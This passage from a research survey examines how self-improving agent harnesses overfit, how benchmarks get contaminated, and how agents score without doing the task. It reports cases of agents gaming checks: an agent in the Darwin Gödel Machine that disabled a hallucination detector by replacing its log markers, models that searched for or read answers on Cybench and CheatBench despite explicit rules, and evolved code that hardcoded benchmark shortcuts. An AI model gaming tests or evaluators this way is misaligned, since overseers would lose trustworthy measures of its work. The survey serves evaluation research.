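To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if reuse had inflated their scores, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. On ImageNet, however, the accuracies in per cent followed

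new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain on the old test thus corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. On both benchmarks, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. When they selected images that nearly all their paid labellers had matched to the right category, average ImageNet accuracy was 2.1 points above the original instead of 11.8 below it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that statistical bias in the replication accounted for most of the ImageNet drop. Correcting for it left about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points unexplained. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some overfitting remains possible, because the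 slope would not change if reuse had inflated every model's original score by the same number of points.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set into two parts, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and Kaggle uses the private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting, even in a competition with about 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, some gaps between the two scores were larger than chance would predict, but they were typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

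The exceptions mostly had small test sets or splits that weren't properly random. One competition had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 examples recorded from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, though they want broader evidence before making it a firm recommendation. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still describes the ImageNet and Kaggle results as a surprise.

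Part of the explanation is that the test set is large. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could score 257,397 models of typical accuracy, fixed in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. Another part is that the models were similar, which makes chance differences between their scores smaller. Any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Blum and Hardt add that researchers are, in effect, running the Ladder by hand when they use a test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best.

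### Searches that read the full task records

Automated tuning of a model's settings is the nearest precedent for a self-improvement loop. The search usually gets a single number back from each trial. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of runs, the search settled on a setting that did worse on new data than one it had already tried.

A harness search may have far fewer tasks and learn far more from each. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit another agent's harness over several rounds, with 110 training tasks, 50 validation tasks and a separate test set of 108. On 50 tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 40% has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The editing model also read the record of every attempt at the training tasks, including the steps that led to each failure.

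We can gauge the danger by counting the harnesses that such a search could have written. Suppose it reads everything and then adds one line of instructions containing 100 bits of information. There are 2^100 possible lines. The bound for candidates fixed in advance covers all of them, so it still applies to whichever line the search picks. With 100 tasks, the bound guarantees the score only to within 60 points, which is too loose to be useful, but with 10,000 tasks the margin shrinks to 6 points.

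Wang and colleagues limit the validation feedback the editing model gets. After each round it receives its validation accuracy, the identifiers of the tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, whether those changes recurred on a rerun, and how often its code raised errors. It is not shown the tasks or the records of the attempts. A list of which of 50 tasks changed can still carry up to 50 bits, while a score out of 50 carries fewer than six. They warn that this feedback can cause validation accuracy to overstate test accuracy.

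The ImageNet and Kaggle results therefore seem a fair guide to validation sets that have thousands of tasks and return only scores. They are much less reassuring about sets of 50 or 100 tasks, and they don't apply to tasks whose records the search has read. However, a harness search often tries only a few similar candidates, which limits overfitting. The actual drop in performance has to be measured on unseen tasks.

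### Contamination

More tasks can average out luck, but they do nothing about contamination. If a share c of the tasks was in the training data, and the model solves those with probability q instead of p, its score is too high by

c(q − p)

no matter how many tasks there are. For example, if a fifth of the tasks leaked and the model solves those 90% of the time instead of 50%, the score is 8 points too high.

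Splitting a leaked benchmark into search, validation and held-out sets doesn't help, because all three contain leaked tasks. A self-improvement loop can make the problem worse. Suppose it adds an instruction telling a coding assistant to recall how the project's developers fixed a similar bug. If the model saw the actual fixes in training, the instruction may raise the score on all three sets without helping the assistant fix new bugs. A loop can also cause contamination itself if it trains the model on its own successful solutions and later tests it on the same tasks.

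Developers with access to the training data can search it for long passages that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and it raises false alarms when a question was public but its answer wasn't. Some benchmark makers also put a canary, a unique string of characters, in their files so that model developers can find the files and remove them, but this method misses copies that someone has pasted elsewhere without the canary.

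Outsiders usually have to test the model itself to find out whether it saw a benchmark's tasks in training. They can give it the first half of a task and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or give it a bug report without the code and ask which file contains the bug. A correct answer suggests that the model has seen the task, but the model may just know a popular project well. Failing these tests is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the task, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to recite it.

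If a model's probabilities are available, testers can check whether it was trained on the test tasks by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them and to similar unpublished text. The result depends on how similar the two texts are. A variant compares the published order of the tasks with shuffled orders, since a model that wasn't trained on the file shouldn't consistently assign a higher probability to the published order. This variant works only if the training data included many of the tasks in that order, and the probabilities it needs are unavailable for many commercial models.

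Testers can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff without special access, but they would need about 600 tasks from each period to detect the 8-point effect above four times out of five. The newer tasks may also differ in ways other than age. Wang and colleagues' best harness solved 42.3% of the test tasks from March 2026 and 37.7% of those from July, but the March tasks were all in Python, while only 20 of the 107 July tasks were. The 4.6-point gap could therefore reflect the programming languages rather than the tasks' age. With about 100 tasks in each set, it could also be due to chance.

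Testers can instead write new tasks that match the old ones as closely as possible and treat any drop in the score as a sign of memorisation. But this can exaggerate memorisation. In the ImageNet replication, blaming the whole 11.7-point drop on it would have overstated its effect at least threefold, by Engstrom and colleagues' estimate. Testers can check for this by running an older model, trained before either set existed, on both. If it loses as many points as the new model, the new tasks are simply harder. This check only works if the older model is good enough to solve a fair number of them.

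## What automatically evolved agents gain on unseen tasks

An evolved harness can outscore the original because it handles this kind of task better, because it suits the particular tasks that guided the search, or because it uses more computing time on each task. The results in several papers on harness evolution do not separate these explanations, because the papers reported scores on the tasks that had guided the search and did not give the original harness extra attempts. More recent experiments have used unseen tasks, given both harnesses equal computing budgets, or done both. Their results range from no gain to gains nearly as large as those on the search tasks.

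### Evolution compared with repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested harness evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They started from a minimal harness with one tool for running commands and used three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each of four methods got five attempts per task:

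- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each informed by a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks with one shared harness, has the model rewrite that harness after reading the records, and continues for five rounds.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task, between attempts at that task.

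The table shows average scores for the three models. In the middle column, no method had access to test results, so the model had to judge its own work. In the last column, the methods could use each task's tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
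| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Running the original harness five times beat evolving it, both with and without tests. Without tests, evolution slightly lowered the average score, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, most of evolution's apparent gain came from having five tries. A single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7% of the tasks, only 2.1 points more than a single attempt with the original.

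Comparing the two on equal budgets is a little unfair to evolution, because developers run the search once and can then use the harness on any number of tasks, whereas repeated attempts need extra compute on every task. Repeated attempts also rely on tests that can pick out a correct one, and such tests are more common on benchmarks than in real work. It therefore matters more whether the evolved harness helps on new tasks than whether it beats repeated attempts on an equal budget.

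Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training tasks (the search set), 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the evolved harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 63.3% to 64.5%, left GPT-5.4's at 72.1%, and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average score was 63.2% before and after.

They read this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the search may simply have found very little. Even on all 89 tasks, where evolution could overfit freely, the single-attempt gain was only those 2.1 points, so there was little improvement to lose on unseen tasks. The ten validation tasks were also a weak guide. If attempts are as random as in the previous section's example, with a variance of 0.09 per attempt, chance alone moves a ten-task score by 9 or 10 points (one standard deviation), and choosing among five harnesses on that basis is close to random. On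 the same assumption, the average test gain of zero has a margin of about 6 points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large gain for this method on these tasks, but not one of 4 or 5 points.

### Rewriting the harness for a single game

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room to improve a harness, because a command tool and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. They therefore tried long games, where an agent has more to learn as it plays. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human.

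One experiment compared a fixed harness with one that the agent could rewrite during play, with a budget of 2,000 actions. Across the 25 public games, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% for each. When the agent could change only its memory, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9, so much of the benefit came from new skills and tools. One of these tools compared successive frames to show what an action had changed. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, rewriting the harness raised the average score by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4.

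The agent built a new harness for each game, and its score was the best it reached in that same game, so these gains don't show transfer to unseen tasks. That is fine if the goal is to do well at a particular game after plenty of practice, but a company can't infer from the score whether its assistant will do better on a bug it has never seen.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, devised a way to estimate how much of a gain comes from each source. Let S(H) be the score of harness H on the search set, H₀ the original harness and H₁ the evolved one. They build two more harnesses for comparison. H₀-scaled is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. H₁-neutral is the evolved harness with its known shortcuts disabled and everything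 else left alone. The three parts of the gain are:

Extra computation: T = S(H₀-scaled) − S(H₀)

Overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H₁-neutral)

Remainder: G = S(H₁-neutral) − S(H₀-scaled)

The three shares add up to the whole gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀). In one run on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the evolved harness raised a small Qwen model's score by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 search tasks. Its code included a rule that warned against large patches, with limits fitted to the search tasks. The reported shares imply that disabling this rule lost three tasks. Giving the original harness three attempts instead of two, to match the evolved harness's use of the model, gained three. The remaining seven came from other changes, such as a warning when an edit changed no files.

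An AI agent searches the harness for shortcuts and proposes the smallest change that disables each one. A person reviews these proposals and how computation is matched. Any shortcut that both miss, or can't separate from useful code, stays in H₁-neutral. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement.

They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution framework. The frameworks were Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent edits harness code after reading earlier candidates and their records; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written advice; and AHE, the method that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used. In 21 of the 25 combinations, the gain on the search set was statistically significant. On average across those 21, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves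 32%. Averaging the published shares by benchmark shows how uneven the picture is:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text games) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

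The 54% therefore mostly reflects results on ALFWorld and LiveMath, which supplied 13 of the 21 combinations. A different choice of benchmarks would have given a very different average.

On LiveMath, all three frameworks found the same flaw in the questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this statement was the right answer every time. Meta-Harness wrote code that picked it without calling the model, SkillOpt made it the default answer, and AHE added an instruction to choose it. On CREATE, which rewards long lists of varied answers, a harness that Meta-Harness evolved called the model 20 times per question.

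### Why held-out games missed the overfitting

The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, where an agent carries out requests such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the changes, evolved a harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The code grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every search game without calling the model. It used a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object, fixed patterns for reading the requests, and a recipe for each kind of chore.

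A held-out test would normally expose a program like this, and Ding and colleagues made theirs harder than usual. The 50 search games covered three types of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Of the 120 held-out games, 20 took place in bedrooms and 75 involved types of chore that were absent from the search games. The program still solved 93.3% of the held-out games.

It could do so because every game came from the same simulator, with the same object names, sentence patterns and rules. The program also contained a rule linking the word "cool" to the fridge, although none of the search games involved cooling anything. Opus 4.8 probably wrote that rule from prior knowledge of this well-known benchmark. Keeping the test games out of the search doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, and testing the smaller model would never reveal it.

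Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the goal. If the goal is only to win at ALFWorld, a short program that needs no language model is an excellent result. But researchers use the benchmark to measure how well language models plan, and a score of 100% doesn't measure the planning of a model that the program never called. Ding and colleagues expect such programs to fail after small changes to the wording or the rules. That is plausible for code that matches fixed strings, though their held-out games did not test it.

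LiveMath's test questions had the same flaw as its search set. The telltale option appeared in 53 of the 124 questions and was always correct. With its evolved harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71. On its own, the combined score of about 60% would have looked like successful transfer.

Held-out tests do reveal overfitting when the test tasks lack the pattern that the harness exploits. Outside ALFWorld, the evolved harness gained less on held-out tasks than on the search set in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as much in eight. In four, it did worse than the original harness.

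Two of those four were on SWE-bench, where the audit had found no overfitting or extra computation and so had assigned the whole gain to the remainder. The search-set gains were only four and six tasks out of 48. Luck may account for much of them, since the framework keeps the highest scorer of many candidates. None of the three formulas has a separate term for luck, so a remainder of 100% means only that the audit found no other explanation for the gain.

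Choosing the final harness by its validation score, a standard safeguard, helped somewhat. In 16 combinations with Meta-Harness, it raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. It improved ten of the 16 results and worsened the other six. The small gain on LiveMath is unsurprising, because a validation set with the same flaw rewards the same shortcut.

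### New tasks after the first round

Developers usually optimise an agent more than once, because new kinds of failure turn up in use, and each new search builds on the earlier changes. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) simulated this with 22 of the hardest tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three methods each got 200 attempts to improve an agent running GPT-5.5 on 12 of them. The study then added the other ten, measured each agent on all 22, and gave each method another 200 attempts on the full set.

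The three methods were Meta-Harness, GEPA and RELAI-VCL. GEPA edits only the prompt, guided by written reflections on earlier attempts. RELAI-VCL can edit prompts, tools, memory and code, but it rejects any change that improves the tasks it is currently working on at the expense of tasks the agent could already do.

| Agent | 12 original tasks, round one | 10 new tasks, round one | All 22, round one | All 22, round two |
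|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

(The original agent had no second round. The paper states the 65% for RELAI-VCL; the other figures for the new tasks follow from the published totals.)

GEPA's prompt shows how its agent could improve on the first 12 tasks and do worse on the next 10. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second, and much of the new text was lessons named after individual tasks. One lesson, for a task about setting up a web server, gave the name and location of the file the test would request. The first changes that Meta-Harness kept were general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and its agent did best on the new tasks.

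In the second round, every Meta-Harness candidate scored worse than its existing agent, yet its final score comes from a new candidate. Keeping the old agent would have left the score at 68.2%. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains compounded only where the search itself guarded against regressions. They suggest, more tentatively, that the rule against regressions also filters out narrow shortcuts, because a change that breaks nothing is more likely to be general.

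The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The three researchers work at RELAI.ai, the company that built the winning method. RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the harness than its rivals, and the experiment did not test it without the rule. Each agent attempted each task twice, so GEPA's poor result on the new tasks was 7 successes in 20 attempts, against 10 for the original agent. In the final results, RELAI-VCL had 34 successes out of 44 and GEPA had 32.

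It is also unclear how much RELAI-VCL's changes would help beyond Terminal-Bench. The changes mention no specific tasks, but several make the agent look for the scripts that will check its work. Looking for a project's tests is sensible in ordinary programming too, but searching the places where this benchmark keeps its checking scripts would help on all 22 tasks and perhaps on few others.

A rule against regressions can protect only the tasks that somebody reruns. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a system without such a rule. After evolving a harness on five benchmarks, Xu continued on a sixth and mixed in some old tasks that the agent had already solved, so that the model editing the harness could see any damage. The last edit added a rule to the harness that made one category of tasks on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks,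 impossible to complete. None of the old tasks in that round belonged to the category, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. A strict rule against regressions would also reject many harmless changes unless each task is attempted repeatedly, because an agent that solves each of 12 tasks 90% of the time will fail at least one of them in 72% of single runs.

### Gains that survived on unseen tasks

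*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much better retention. Its system evolves a harness for the model Qwen3.6-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosing failures and writing the changes. Each candidate is first tested on a sample of training tasks, where its runs must be free of infrastructure faults, its new code must actually have run, and its improvement over the parent must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Candidates that pass are then tested on the full training set. Each score below averages three attempts per task, and the test tasks were not used in the search.

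| Benchmark | Gain on training tasks (points) | Gain on test tasks (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 148% |
| LiveCode | 21.0 | 13.7 | 65% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7 | 11.7 | 92% |
| BrowseComp+ | 16.1 | 13.9 | 86% |
| GDPval | 8.4 | 9.2 | 110% |
| AppWorld | 17.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| SWE-bench | 13.9 | 5.1 | 37% |

The first six test gains are statistically significant, but the SWE-bench gain, measured on only 26 test tasks, is not. Luo and colleagues warn that the retained share is a ratio of two noisy numbers, so a value of 148% does not mean that the harness works better on unseen tasks. The test gains are their stronger evidence.

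More computation doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. On LiveCode and Omni-MATH, the evolved harness solved more test tasks with one attempt at each than the original harness did with the best of three. On the other five benchmarks, the original's best of three was ahead, but that comparison assumes someone can always recognise a correct attempt.

Most of the changes that worked repaired a fault in the model. Qwen3.6-27B often used up its reasoning budget and then returned an empty answer. The evolved harness detects this and tries again with reasoning switched off. This repair doesn't depend on the task's subject, so it should carry over to new tasks. It carries over to new models only if they share the fault. On Omni-MATH, the same changes raised a larger Qwen model's score by 11.0 points. Gemini 3 Flash tended to reason too little, and the changes lowered its score by 1.5 points.

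Luo and colleagues also compared HarnessBank with GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose gains on five test sets were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. But those two systems used Qwen3.6-27B to propose changes, while HarnessBank used the much stronger Opus 4.8, so the comparison can't show that HarnessBank's search method is better.

Transfer was less consistent for *MemoHarness*, which stores records of past attempts and uses them to adjust its harness to each new task. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that it raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 72.2% to 80.6% on 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. Without further search, the same harness also raised six other models' Terminal-Bench scores by 4 to 23 points.

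When Huang and colleagues moved the harness to six other benchmarks, it gained 3 points on two, 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro and almost nothing on the other three, two of which left little or no room for improvement. The SWE-Bench Pro scores, 0.706 and 0.765, match 12 and 13 successes out of 17, so that gain may be a single task. They acknowledge that they have no confidence intervals and did not test the system's components separately in every setting.

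Xu's main experiment contrasts most sharply with the zero result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 because it used the same version of the benchmark. A model started from a 49-line harness and rewrote it over five rounds, each with 60 fresh tasks from five benchmarks. On held-out tasks, the average score rose by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and by 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Terminal-Bench tasks alone, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, averaged over three separate evolution runs.

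Weaker models did not do as well. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna had written code to shorten the conversation history when it grew too long, and this code sometimes deleted the user's requests. When runs then went on too long, Luna attributed this to repeated useless attempts and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The loop accepted any new version that ran without crashing, so it did not stop the decline.

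### What may account for the disagreement

The gain seems to depend largely on what was wrong with the original harness. Xu's starting version had no limit on the length of command output, so one careless search could return more text than the model could read and end the run. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, the average score rose by 12.5 points, but most of that came from one benchmark where the original harness kept crashing on long output. The gain on the other four averaged 1.6 points and could be due to chance.

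The starting harness in the study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues probably had fewer faults of this kind. With it, GPT-5.4 solved about 75% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 67% of Xu's held-out tasks with the 49-line harness. Because the tasks differ, this is only weak evidence that evolution's first gains come from repairing basic defects, that these repairs transfer well, and that mostly task-specific improvements remain when there are no such defects. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

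The studies also used different amounts of training material. Xu's search used 300 tasks, each only once, and could add at most 500 lines of code in the first round and 100 in the last. In earlier trials without that limit, the harness had accumulated patterns that applied only to individual tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used the same 45 tasks in every round, which gives a search more opportunity to memorise them. Neither study varied these choices separately, so we can only guess at their effect.

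Stricter statistics are a less convincing explanation. When Luo and colleagues removed the significance check on Terminal-Bench 2, the final harness scored the same on the test tasks. The check mainly kept candidates with illusory gains out of the archive and let the search stop on time.

Some of the retained gains might also shrink under an audit like the one by Ding and colleagues. HarnessBank's test tasks come from the same benchmarks as its training tasks, so both would share any flaw like the one in LiveMath. Its best-documented repair is not such a shortcut. But gains have not transferred reliably on software tasks, where the audit found the largest remainder. Two of the harnesses in that audit did worse on held-out SWE-bench tasks, HarnessBank's gain there could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified both before and after evolution.

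Several of these results are too imprecise to contradict each other. Under the earlier assumption about randomness, detecting a true gain of 5 points four times out of five would take about 280 test tasks if each harness attempts each task twice, or about 70 if it attempts each task eight times. The Terminal-Bench test sets of known size in these studies had between 18 and 34 tasks.

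## Systems that score without doing the task

Testing on fresh tasks usually reveals overfitting, but it may not reveal reward hacking, however many tasks are used, because the evaluator gives credit for something other than doing the task. If the coding assistant could alter the program that counts its passed tests, it could score 100% on the search, validation and held-out sets, because the same program scores all three.

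An agent can score without doing the task if it can reach the answers, if it can change the code or records that the evaluator relies on, or if the evaluator checks only for a sign of the work, such as a line in a log. Many researchers call this behaviour cheating. The word describes what the agent did and need not imply that it meant to deceive anyone.

### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment began with a real fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI explains that the invented log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its untested changes as tested.

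Zhang and colleagues gave the system 150 iterations to fix this and scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code inserted special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating tool use. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without imitations and, only if it achieved that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

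Agent 96 scored 1.67 without hacking. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that invented results were easier to detect, and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. The second change replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a different log format, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. The detector could then find nothing, even if the model kept inventing results.

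It isn't clear whether agent 114 meant to disable the detector. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and a comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format, so the change may have been tidying that happened to disable the check. Either way, the control program would favour agent 114 because it scored higher than the agent that had partly solved the problem. Testing agent 114 on another hundred tasks would not have changed that.

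The system records each agent's ancestry and the exact edits that produced it, and Sakana AI says this record let the researchers catch the problem quickly. This was a fairly easy case because the edit was short, came only two steps from the start, and changed code that the researchers had explicitly protected. A reviewer would find a similar edit harder to spot in the middle of several hundred new lines.

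Hiding the checking code seems to help, since Zhang and colleagues saw more hacking when the agents could read it, though they give no rates. Similarly, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found hacking in every attempt at certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

### Full marks on eight benchmarks

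Buntz describes an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They built an agent solely to exploit the scoring. It scored 100%, or close to it, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth, without solving any of the tasks. The researchers attributed this more to a general failure to isolate the evaluator from the agent than to individual bugs.

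The team has since automated this kind of audit with a tool called BenchJack, described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). BenchJack maps the places where an evaluator handles data that the agent controls, looks for flaws there, builds an exploit, and checks that the exploit works in a normal run.

These audits show which exploits are possible, but they don't show whether ordinary agents use them. If a purpose-built exploit scores 100% on a benchmark, that doesn't mean any published score on it is false. But a self-improvement loop also searches for higher scores, and it may find the same flaws.

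### How often ordinary agents cheat

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode studied what agents do when nobody has asked them to find flaws. In *Every Model Cheats*, they ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which the agent must recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a plain instruction not to look up or directly read the answer, and a severe instruction that listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure.

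That gave 1,518 records. A language model audited each one, a program searched for suspicious patterns the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The analysis leaves out 23 records from one model that mostly gave up without trying.

| Instruction | Puzzles with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Passes that involved cheating | Passes without cheating, as a share of all puzzles |
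|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% (78 of 210) | 26.1% |
| Plain | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% (30 of 204) | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% (11 of 185) | 34.4% |

(The pass rates for the two instructions follow from the published totals.)

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. One earlier audit of Cybench had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs, and another in only 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues found more partly because they counted failed attempts to cheat. They also counted a web search as cheating if its wording showed that the agent was looking for the published solution, whether or not it found one.

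The word "cheating" also fits the first row less well than the others. Nearly all the cheating in that condition was web search, and the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. The 37.1% is therefore a good reason to distrust the pass rate as a measure of skill, but it is not evidence that models disobey a third of the time. The last row is better evidence of disobedience, because eight models still had passes that involved cheating after reading an explicit list of what not to do. In seven cases, the agent mentioned the rule before breaking it.

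Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two cleanly. But it solved nine cleanly with the plain instruction, so it could probably have solved most of those ten without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20. Across all the models, the severe instruction removed most of the cheating and lowered the pass rate by about five points. That drop seems a fairer estimate of the inflation than the 15-point gap between passes and clean passes in the first row, though some of the remaining passes may rely on solutions the models remembered from training, which this audit could not detect.

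The instructions worked better against some routes to the answer than others. Between the first condition and the last, attempts that involved web search fell from 161 to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the agent's own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the test environment began to do so. The numbers are small, and because each puzzle was run only once, Kouremetis and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four puzzles or fewer for a single model.

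### Planted opportunities

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures the behaviour more deliberately. It covers ten categories of work, including mathematics, writing, protein design and software. In most of them, the assignment makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, and the researchers plant a clue that leads to the answer or to someone else's submission. For example, an agent that has to work out a photograph's location from its visual details may notice a pointer to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but reading the file counts as cheating, even if the agent admits it afterwards.

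The overall rates for nine current agents ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, where cheating means seeking out the project's existing fix for a bug, the rate was 0% for three agents and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The overall figure averages ten categories, one of which, sycophancy, measures how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions or interests, not how often it cheats.

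Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the prompt and measured four of the agents again:

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to work independently | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The harness also affected how often the model cheated. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's harness to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Harness evolution could therefore make a system cheat more without changing its weights. A reminder not to cheat is part of the harness, so a loop that can edit the prompt will delete the reminder if doing so raises the score.

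CheatBench is less informative about how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task contains bait. In at least four categories, honest work also has almost no chance of passing the checker. The checker for one set of jigsaw puzzles rejects the true number of pieces, and the one for protein design accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. An agent that does these tasks correctly is therefore rejected repeatedly while the answer is close by.

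Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible, since an agent that recognises a task as broken may reasonably conclude that the usual rules don't apply. They found that this matters a great deal in a chess test by another group, which asked agents to beat the best chess programs. When they changed one sentence, so that the test was about playing "with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% to 15%. (There were only 20 games per version.)

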